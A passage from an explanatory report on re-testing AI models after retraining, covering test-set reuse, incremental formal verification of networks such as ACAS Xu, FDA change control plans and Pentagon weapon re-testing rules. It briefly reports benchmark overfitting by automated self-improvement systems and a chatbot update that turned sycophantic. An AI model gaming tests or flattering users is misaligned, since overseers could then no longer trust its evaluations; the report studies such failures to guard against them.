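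The team can avoid the higher number by replacing the set as soon as a version passes. Until then, the developers have received only "fail" results, so only one sequence of results is possible and the lower number is enough. *TAME* (2026), which covers systems that propose changes to themselves, also replaces the set after a fixed number of accepted changes. In its formula, an accepted change widens the margin of error far more than a rejected one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is stricter and requires a fresh sample for every candidate, collected only after the candidate is final.

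Renggli and colleagues tried ease.ml/ci on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. The standard formula required more than 44,000 labels, but the organisers had published only 5,509. Those were enough to judge whether each model was two points better, within a margin of about two points, because successive models differed on no more than 10% of the cases.

Automated development reuses a test set far more than testing 32 versions does. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes to a forest-type classifier in each of 200 rounds. When the system adopted whichever change scored best on the same 2,000 cases, it adopted roughly 390 changes over 30 runs, and 75 of them brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 cases.

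Their own method, REUSE, adopted no such change. It counts corrections and negative flips, then calculates the chance of a result at least as favourable if each were a coin toss. For 70 corrections against 50 negative flips, that chance is about 4%. REUSE adopts a change only if the chance is much smaller than this, and the threshold falls further as the rounds go on and it adopts more changes. The language model is given no scores, only which change the system adopted, if any.

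REUSE adopted about 3 changes per run instead of 13, yet the final accuracy was almost the same, with gains of 7.02 and 7.04 points. The useless changes were therefore mostly harmless in this experiment. They would matter more where each new version can introduce its own negative flips, or where an organisation has to approve and install every version.

Ordinary reuse of test sets may also do less damage than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little sign of such damage, but those competitions mostly reported a single score. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. The winner on the reused test set failed to win on fresh cases in 95% of trials when the attacker learned about performance on separate tasks,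 and in 49% when the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score. A team that retrains once a week will not make that many attempts, though an automated system might.

This creates a conflict for anyone trying to reduce negative flips. Engineers need a list of the broken cases to understand what went wrong, but that list is the most detailed feedback a test can give, and a model trained to fix those cases will do better on them than on similar ones. The team can resolve this by keeping two test sets. Developers can study the first as closely as they like, while someone else holds the second and tells them only whether a version passed. The Pentagon's independent datasets are based on the same idea.

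Dividing the data this way is harder when cases are scarce. A drone mission that photographs 20 objects could provide 10 for retraining and 10 for a sealed test. If the new model finds all 10, it could still miss about a quarter of the objects on that seabed.

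## Reusing a safety proof after a network's weights change

Testing a sample of inputs can miss rare failures, no matter how many tests a team runs. For certain small networks, engineers can instead use formal verification to prove that none of the infinitely many inputs in a given range produces a forbidden output. The proof applies to only one set of weights, so retraining invalidates it. Because a new proof can take hours or days, researchers have looked for ways to reuse work from the old one.

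### ACAS Xu and one of its safety properties

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft on avoiding collisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the system's developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement.

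Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, which describe where the other aircraft is, where it is heading and how fast both aircraft are flying. It scores five possible pieces of advice: keep the present course ("clear of conflict"), or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen.

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none failed and the encounters were representative, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2 in a million with 95% confidence. The system could still fail at an input between the simulated ones.

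One standard property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one. For a computer, this property is written as a set of conditions on the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Its direction from this aircraft's nose | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4° either side) |
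| Its heading relative to this aircraft's | at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite) |
| This aircraft's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| The other aircraft's speed | at least 960 feet per second |
| **Required output** | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

Katz and colleagues proved that this property holds for all 42 networks it applies to, in just under eight hours of computing. It is a weak requirement, because at those speeds the aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in under a second, and a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it. Other properties cover other situations, such as an aircraft approaching from the left.

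For one of those properties, the search found an input at which a network broke the rule and disagreed with the original table. The researchers wrote that retraining would correct this. Retraining would also have invalidated their existing proofs for that network.

### Bounding and splitting

A hidden neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero. Take a made-up network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and one such neuron, *h* = max(0, *x*). Its output is

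*y* = 1.5 + *x* − 2*h*

and the property to prove is that *y* never falls below zero.

A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, first calculates a rough lower bound on *y*. Since *x* is at least −1 and *h* is at most 1, *y* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is too loose to settle the question, because *x* = −1 and *h* = 1 can't occur together.

The verifier then splits the range at zero, where the neuron switches on. If *x* is zero or more, *h* equals *x*, so *y* = 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. If *x* is negative, *h* is zero, so *y* = 1.5 + *x*, which is also at least 0.5. The two halves cover every possible input, so the property holds.

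This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting inconclusive pieces on more neurons until it has proved every piece or found a real input that breaks the property. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ pieces, but most neurons never need splitting. The proofs of the head-on property took about 1,240 splits per network. A verifier can also split the inputs, for instance into distances above and below 1,650 feet, which works well with five inputs but badly with thousands of pixels.

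### Starting from the old splits

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, noticed that verifying a network and a slightly altered copy usually takes similar splits. Suppose an update changes the 2 in the made-up network to 2.2. The verifier can skip the bound for the whole range, which failed last time, and bound only the two halves. Their lower bounds are now 0.3 and 0.5, which shows that the property still holds with two calculations instead of three.

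If the update changes the 2 to 2.6, the same check on the right-hand half finds that *y* = −0.1 at *x* = 1, so the property fails. The verifier can reuse the splits from the old proof, but it has to check every piece again because the old proof is not evidence about the new network.

Their tool, IVAN, works as follows:

1. It verifies the old network and stores the tree of splits, with the lower bound it calculated for each piece.
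2. It scores each split by how much the bound rose on the side where it rose less.
3. It removes the splits that helped too little. Beneath each removed split it keeps one of the two branches, the one whose bound had changed less.
4. It calculates bounds on the new network for the pieces at the ends of this smaller tree.
5. It splits any inconclusive piece further, favouring neurons that were useful in the old proof.

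In the researchers' small example, verifying the new network from scratch took nine bound calculations, reusing the whole tree took five, and reusing a pruned tree took three. A badly chosen tree can waste time, but any proof it produces is still valid because the tree's end pieces always cover the whole range.

For changes confined to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues also calculated how far the weights can move before the old splits might no longer suffice. The limit is roughly the margin by which the old proof succeeded, divided by the largest signal that can enter that layer. In the made-up network, the margin is 0.5 and *h* is at most 1, so the weight can rise by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5. They had no such limit for changes throughout a network, which ordinary retraining produces.

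### The changes tested and the speed-ups

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on ACAS Xu and on five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons. For the classifiers, the property was that small changes to an image's pixels would not alter its classification. IVAN's geometric mean speedup over starting from scratch was 2.4 times for the image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. The table shows the ratios of total time for each kind of change, where a ratio below 1 means reuse was slower.

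| Change to the weights | Five image classifiers | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 16-bit integers | 1.9 to 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Rounded to 8-bit integers | 1.3 to 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Every weight changed at random by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 | not reported |
| Every weight changed at random by 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 | not reported |
| Every weight changed at random by 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 | not reported |

Most of the gain came from hard cases. The best one fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while easy ones sometimes became slightly slower.

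None of these changes came from retraining. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by 2% disturbs a network more than fine-tuning usually does, since fine-tuning often alters only some layers. That may be true of light fine-tuning, but they didn't test it by fine-tuning a network. At 10%, reuse was slower for four of the five classifiers.

Compression is therefore the best-supported use. A team that has proved a property of the full-precision network can prove the same property faster for the rounded version that goes on the aircraft.

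### What later work has added

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents another early method that reuses old results, and its efficiency also depends on the size of the modification. Later researchers have improved the search and identified its limits.

In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the order in which the verifier visits the old pieces, to try those most likely to contain a failure first. Their tool, Olive, clearly beat earlier methods when the new network broke the property and matched IVAN when it didn't. This helps teams find out quickly when retraining has produced a faulty network.

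The verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records combinations of neuron states that it has proved impossible and never examines them again, which made it up to 1.9 times as fast. But these proofs hold only for later, narrower queries about the same network. Once the weights change, a combination that was impossible may become possible.

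Another way to reuse a proof is to store "templates", ranges of values inside the network that the verifier has already shown to be safe. If a new question leads only to values within a template, the verifier can stop there. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues found that the benefit varied widely between networks and training methods, and that templates sometimes slowed verification down. Their tool skips templates when they seem unlikely to help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

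Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the proof before the update. They calculate a region of weight values in which every network satisfies the property, then move any update that falls outside back into it. In the made-up network, the region is every value of the changed weight up to 2.5. If training gives 2.6, the engineers use 2.5 and need no new proof, whatever data they trained on. For a unit that retrains often, this is more attractive than a faster verifier.

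The drawback is that the model can't adapt beyond the region, even if its new surroundings require it. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the idea to reinforcement learning agents, notes that the bounds from one common method become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region.

Engineers can also try to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this with networks that were pruned, and perhaps retrained, after validation. The method also suits compression, but it suits adaptation less well, because a team that retrains a model for a new kind of mine wants some of its answers to change.

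### The size of network within reach

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks in that round ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights.

The largest figure belongs to an image classifier called VGGNet16, and the 18 questions about it concern only changes to the pixels of particular images, in some cases a single pixel. The two vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

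For ACAS Xu, ordinary verifiers may now be fast enough without reusing earlier proofs. The competition allows at most six hours for all 186 questions about it, so a team that retrains overnight could at least attempt every proof from scratch. A two- to fourfold speed-up from reuse would matter more to a team that has only an hour, or many candidate versions to check.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Even a correct verifier's proof usually applies to exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the device.

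### Reuse after retraining in the field

IVAN needs both networks to have the same architecture, since its tree refers to individual neurons. If engineers add an output for a new type of mine, the old tree has to be adapted. If they retrain from a new random starting point, neuron 17 in the new network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the old one, so the old tree's splits probably won't help. Splits on inputs such as distance might survive retraining better, because a distance has the same meaning in both networks, but Ugare and colleagues did not test this.

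Reusing a proof is most likely to help when engineers continue training from the old weights and change them only a little. To lose less time when reuse doesn't help, they can run IVAN and an ordinary verifier in parallel and take whichever result comes first.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Writing the right property is hard even for ACAS Xu. One of the ten that Katz and colleagues checked required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then learned that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The proofs also cover only the networks. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, or that its sensors will measure distance correctly.

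ACAS Xu's inputs have physical meanings, so "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles. A mine recogniser instead receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write conditions on those values that are true of every sonar image of a mine and false of every image of a rock. Such conditions would themselves be a perfect mine recogniser, which could be used to check the network or replace it.

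Researchers can verify that small changes to the pixels of one labelled image do not change the network's answer. This proof does not cover a half-buried mine, or one seen from another side, because such images differ from the labelled one by far more. If an analyst has labelled a mine as a rock, the proof would only show that the network consistently gives that wrong label when the pixels change slightly.

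One competition benchmark partly avoids this problem. It connects the network under test to a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from the vehicle's distance and four numbers describing the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the true one across a range of values for those five numbers. Engineers might do something similar with simulated sonar images of mines, but the proof would cover only images the generator can produce, and an enemy's new mine may not resemble any of them.

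The acceptable outputs for "gives honest advice" are as hard to define as the inputs. A language model produces scores for possible next words, and a verifier would need a condition on those scores that separates honest replies from flattery. Whether a reply is honest depends on facts outside the model and on what the user asked, so the same praise can be honest about one business plan and false about another. OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy after April 2025 because a grader can judge a sample of replies without a formal definition, but a proof about all possible replies would need one.

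## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

The manufacturer of a medical AI system can specify before retraining which tests the new version must pass, even though nobody can formally define every safe answer the system might give. Since December 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers do this in a document called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device. If the manufacturer later changes the device as the plan describes and the new version passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

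Without a plan for updates approved in advance, a maker must generally file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of its device. Carvalho (2025) notes that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. A company that retrained its model every three months could have four more versions ready before it received a decision on the first.

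### The law and the guidance

The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added on 29 December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined Change Control Plans For Devices* (2023), a maker needs no supplemental application for a change consistent with an approved plan. That clause covers premarket approval, the strictest review. A parallel clause covers the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one the FDA has already authorised. Nearly all radiology AI takes this route. The FDA also accepts plans for new kinds of device that have no equivalent.

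The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The latest version keeps the same three-part plan. The FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But the FDA says that a maker that departs from an authorised plan would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the agency can seize or ask a court to block.

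### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the maker describes the planned modifications. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for one group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

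The second part, the modification protocol, has four components.

| Component | What the maker sets out |
|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect and label new cases, and keep the test cases away from its developers |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or observed drift |
| Performance evaluation | The measurements, statistical tests and limits that decide whether a new version passes |
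| Update procedures | How it will install the new version, inform users and monitor the device afterwards |

Several of the FDA's recommendations address problems also seen in other fields. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, just as a mine recogniser should not be tested on the seabed it was trained on. Makers should re-test specifications that the change might affect unintentionally. If the software controls hardware, they should also test the hardware's behaviour. They must compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces.

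The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker considers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Suppose a maker plans to make a heart monitor more sensitive and to let it accept signals from a cheaper, noisier sensor. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could cause constant false alarms. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT went wrong in a similar way, when changes that had seemed harmless individually caused problems in combination.

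### From a planned change to a release

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers for the limits, but says a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

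Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the allowed margin is 3 percentage points. The maker runs the original and updated versions on 1,000 recorded episodes that its developers have never seen. A score of 87% for the updated version would not be enough, because a version whose true sensitivity is below 87% could reach that score by luck. Usually, the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity must lie above −3 points.

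| Patients | Episodes | Original detects | New version detects | Newly detected | Newly missed | Change in points, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 895 | 25 | 30 | −2.0 to 1.0 |
| Over 80 years old | 100 | 90 | 84 | 2 | 8 | −12.1 to 0.1 |

False alarms fall from 800 to 600 in 10,000 hours of recordings from stable patients. The new version therefore meets both main limits. But among patients over 80, it misses 16 episodes in 100, while the original missed 10.

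Whether this version passes depends on the plan the maker wrote before it saw these results. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will evaluate separately, but doesn't prescribe a list or a margin for each group. This version fails if the plan applies the 3-point margin to patients over 80. If the plan sets no limit for that group, the maker could release it and still be following the plan.

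Testing a limit for a small group also requires enough cases. Even if the new version had gained five episodes and lost five among the 100 older patients, the interval would have run from −6.2 to 6.2, and the new version would have failed despite being no worse. If two equally good versions disagree on a tenth of episodes, the maker needs about 870 episodes from that group to have an 80% chance of passing. A plan with ten patient groups and a strict margin for each can therefore require more data than the maker will ever collect. Reviewers have to accept fewer groups or wider margins, and it is better that they argue about this before the product is finished.

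When a version misses a limit, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted recordings. This exception is reasonable, but the maker runs the investigation and benefits from finding such a cause.

Suppose the protocol allows another attempt. The maker adds recordings from older patients, retrains, and collects a fresh test set that includes 900 episodes from patients over 80. The original version detects 810 of these and the new version 813, with 48 newly detected and 45 newly missed. The interval is now −1.8 to 2.4 points, so the new version passes for this group, and it also meets the other limits. The maker documents the change, puts the new performance figures in the labelling, tells hospitals what is different, installs the update and monitors the device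 in use. The FDA also asks makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. These are easier to set before anyone is under pressure to keep the new one.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that followed this route. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). Its makers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version did not perform worse than the previous one by more than an allowed margin in any patient group.

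### Changes that need a new submission

In the intensive-care example, the FDA also imagines that retraining unexpectedly enables the model to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but has to file a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The FDA sets similar limits in its other examples.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
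|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, but tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting air around a collapsed lung |

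The ventilator case is the strictest. The maker had described the change in its plan and departed from it only in the reference standard, the method for establishing the right answer. Changing the reference standard can make a failing model pass. Approving the plan means approving a particular test, so the approval would mean little if the maker could change the test afterwards.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too. The FDA says it would then focus on what is new, so a maker whose device is otherwise unchanged should not have to justify the whole device again.

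### Automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, including plans for devices that learn continuously. It regards these plans as more complex, suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go, and advises them to discuss such plans with the agency early. None of its six worked examples involves a device that updates itself. *AEGIS* notes that, in practice, makers generally lock their models after authorisation.

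This is difficult partly because the device, rather than a test team, would have to apply the limits and reject any update that failed. The test set would also quickly become less reliable, since a monitor that updated every night would be tested on the same sealed cases 365 times a year. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent repeated use from biasing the results, but sets no maximum number of uses.

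Makers may also adapt a device to each hospital. They must say which local conditions justify a different version, and the labelling must cover the version each hospital has. In the FDA's ventilator example, the maker retrains the model to suit a group of patients at particular sites, checks it against patient outcomes and harmful events, and installs it only at those sites.

Local versions can fit their patients better, but each one needs its own evidence. If 40 hospitals each had their own version of the intensive-care monitor, and each version needed 870 test episodes, the maker would have to collect 34,800 episodes. A single hospital might need years to provide its 870. Testing all 40 versions together would take fewer episodes, but one version could miss far too much even if the average were good.

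### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) so far, though studies disagree on how few. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study by Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers a single year, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers one specialty.

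| Devices studied | Number | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (Dabek and colleagues) | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| AI devices authorised in 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Radiology AI devices on the FDA's list | 870 | 34 (3.9%) |

These counts can't all be right if they use the same definitions. The study of 2024 found 15 radiology devices with plans in that year, while the radiology review found 12 in all years other than 2025. Inconsistent public records may be one reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database didn't match the device's own public summary, and the reviewers had to decide which was correct. The radiology review also reports a total of 170 devices with plans across all specialties, but this includes devices without AI, which the law also covers.

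Plans are becoming more common. Of the 34 radiology devices, 22 obtained clearance in 2025, the year after the FDA published its detailed advice. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, and concluded that unidentified barriers must be stopping other makers from doing the same.

The public learns only part of what is in a plan. Dabek and colleagues found published lists of modifications for 90% of the 43 devices, modification protocols for 83%, user-notification plans for 74% and impact assessments for 72%. Since the FDA expects every plan to contain the three main parts, the gaps probably reflect what makers disclosed more than what they submitted. In the radiology review, public summaries averaged 5 on an eight-point scale, and some devices scored zero. None included a predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining, so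 a hospital can't tell from these documents how far a device's performance may decline before its maker has to act.

Notifying users is another weak point. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, but only 33% displayed a notice in the software and 30% contacted users directly (some used more than one method). A revised manual is an unreliable way to tell doctors that a device may now make different mistakes from the ones they have learned to expect.

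### What advance approval gains

The main argument for these plans is that reviewers do their work before anyone urgently needs the answer. By the time a retrained model is finished, its maker has spent money on it and hospitals may be waiting for it. It is then easy to dismiss a 6-point loss among older patients as the result of a small sample, but harder if the maker has already agreed not to release a model with such a loss. OpenAI had no such agreement in April 2025, when it had to weigh good ratings against testers' feeling that something was off. Proposals to approve retraining procedures for weapons rely on the same reasoning.

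Plans also give makers less reason to keep an outdated model in use. In Europe, the paperwork for each significant change often leads makers to sell a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*. Under a US plan, the maker can correct for drift as soon as it completes its tests.

Advance approval removes the wait for a regulator, but it doesn't make the tests faster. The maker still has to collect new cases, label them and wait for enough patients from each group. Skipping the regulator's review helps if it would have taken a year, but re-testing will still be slow if the data takes just as long to collect.

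### Changes nobody foresaw

Critics point out that a plan helps only with changes the maker can anticipate when applying for authorisation. According to the European analysis, makers of innovative AI devices often can't do this. For example, a hospital may start using a new treatment, or researchers may find a much better kind of model a year after authorisation.

This is a real limit, but the maker has to foresee only the remedy, not the cause. A maker can plan to retrain on data from recent patients whenever sensitivity falls below a set level, without knowing whether a new scanner or a new virus will cause the drop. Planning for a new kind of model is much harder, because its risks may differ from any that the FDA considered. Such a change goes through ordinary review, as it would have without a plan. A broader plan would give the maker more freedom, but reviewers would be approving changes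 they couldn't assess.

### Tests run by the maker

A more serious objection is that the company selling the update also tests it, and the FDA doesn't see the results before release. Makers run their own tests for ordinary submissions too, but the agency can question those results before the device goes on the market. Under a plan, the maker has to generate the same evidence and keep it on file. An inspector may find a flawed test only after patients have been exposed to the new version.

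Fixed limits and sealed test data leave the maker less room to choose a favourable result. They don't help if the labels are wrong or if the investigation of a failed test is too lenient. Having an outside body hold the sealed cases would answer much of this objection. Somebody would have to pay for that and keep the cases up to date.

The problem grows when another AI model does the grading. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. A maker that uses such a judge to choose between versions may pick the one that best suits the judge's errors. The paper proposes that makers then obtain an independent clinical evaluation of the change, but nobody has yet tested whether this is feasible. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative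 AI. The agency suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests after a modification, and asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine.

### Many small steps away from the approved device

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that an algorithm that keeps changing could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Small permitted losses can add up. If each new version of the intensive-care monitor may be up to 3 percentage points less sensitive than the last, four updates that each pass could lower its sensitivity from 90% to 78%.

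The FDA addresses this by having each updated version compared with the original device. If every version must stay within 3 points of the original, the limit remains 87% however many updates there are. The U.S. Code applies a similar rule to competitors seeking 510(k) clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. They must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not one the original maker changed later under a plan. The changed version can be used for such comparisons only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

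Comparing a new version with the original can also let performance decline, because the test should use current patients, and the original may perform worse on them than it did when the FDA reviewed it. If the original's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, a new version at 78% may pass. A plan therefore also needs a fixed minimum, such as the targets that the Fibresolve update had to meet. Each patient group needs the same protection. Fibresolve's makers compared results for each group with those of the previous version, and if they did only this at every update, performance for a group could fall slightly each time.

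Negative flips can also accumulate while sensitivity stays constant. If each of five updates catches 20 new episodes but misses 20 that the previous version caught, the total stays the same, but the final version may miss up to 100 kinds of episode that the original would have caught. To find them, the maker has to count flips against the original device as well as the previous version.

Reports of harm after release are a poor substitute for re-testing. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, because nobody has to report a slow decline in accuracy. If a monitor's sensitivity fell by two percentage points, each missed episode would look like an isolated failure to the hospital where it happened. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

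### The European Union's rule

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems across sectors, whereas each sector in the United States has its own regulator, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law. A maker could therefore satisfy one set of rules and still need a new assessment under the other. A proposed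 reform of the device law would add predetermined change control plans to it. International regulators have agreed on principles for such plans, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act was to apply its high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

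## Pentagon rules on re-testing and the 30-day deployment target

A medical device maker can agree with the FDA, before retraining a model, on which tests the new version must pass. Weapons have no outside regulator of this kind. The Pentagon buys and uses these systems, and largely decides for itself how much to re-test them after a change. Two public documents set out its rules. In 2026 the department began to push for much faster deployment of AI, and listed testing among the areas where it wanted to remove obstacles.

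The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing (trials under realistic conditions) of military systems that use AI. The department now calls itself the Department of War and uses that name on its 2026 documents.

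### Which systems the rules cover

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until methods for testing them mature. The directive does not exclude them, but it applies only to weapons.

| System that has changed | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that recognises its own targets, trained on labelled images | Applies | Applies |
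| Mine-hunting drone like those in Project AMMO | Does not apply if the drone is unarmed | Probably applies |
| Armed jet flown by an agent like the X-62A's | Applies | Does not apply, because the agent learned by reinforcement learning |
| Chatbot that suggests targets to planners | Applies only if the chatbot counts as part of a weapon system | Does not apply |

The chatbot is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank them, so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot connected to a weapon qualifies. A planning tool at headquarters probably falls outside both documents.

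### Checks after a change

Suppose the Army has a small attack drone that patrols an area, recognises enemy missile launchers and strikes them on its own. It has passed its operational tests and a senior review. The enemy then covers its launchers with nets, the drone begins to overlook them, and engineers retrain its recognition model on 400 new images.

Section 3 of the directive applies to any change after the first operational test. The changed system must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. On this drone, those features might include the abort command, the boundary of the patrol area and the time limit on a search. Testers must use the department's best methods, with automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the Pentagon's operational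 tests, directs this work. How much re-testing a new version gets therefore depends heavily on that office.

The testers must also look for new operating states. In the directive, an operating state is a variable that reflects the system's status, and a state transition matrix describes which state can follow which. A simple matrix for the drone might look like this.

| Current state | Can start searching | Can start tracking | Can start attacking | Can abort |
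|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | No | No | – | Yes |

If the engineers also add a "circling" state, in which the drone looks at an unclear object from a second angle, that state needs its own tests. Testers might check that the drone still obeys an abort command while circling. The new state also changes the matrix, which may require a new operational test of the whole system.

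Retraining the recogniser doesn't change the states or the matrix. The drone can still go from tracking to attacking, but different vehicles may now cause it to. The two specific triggers therefore suit changes to the control logic better than changes to a learned model. For the retrained recogniser, the tester has to rely on the general duty to carry out appropriate tests.

That duty is open to interpretation, because the directive doesn't define a critical safety feature. Suppose the testers run both versions on 3,000 images of civilian vehicles, including 150 fuel tankers. Each version mistakes six vehicles for launchers, or 0.2%. The old version's mistakes were all lorries other than tankers, but five of the new version's are tankers, perhaps because a tanker under a tarpaulin looks like a launcher under a net. The overall error rate is unchanged, but the rate for tankers has risen from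 zero to 3.3%.

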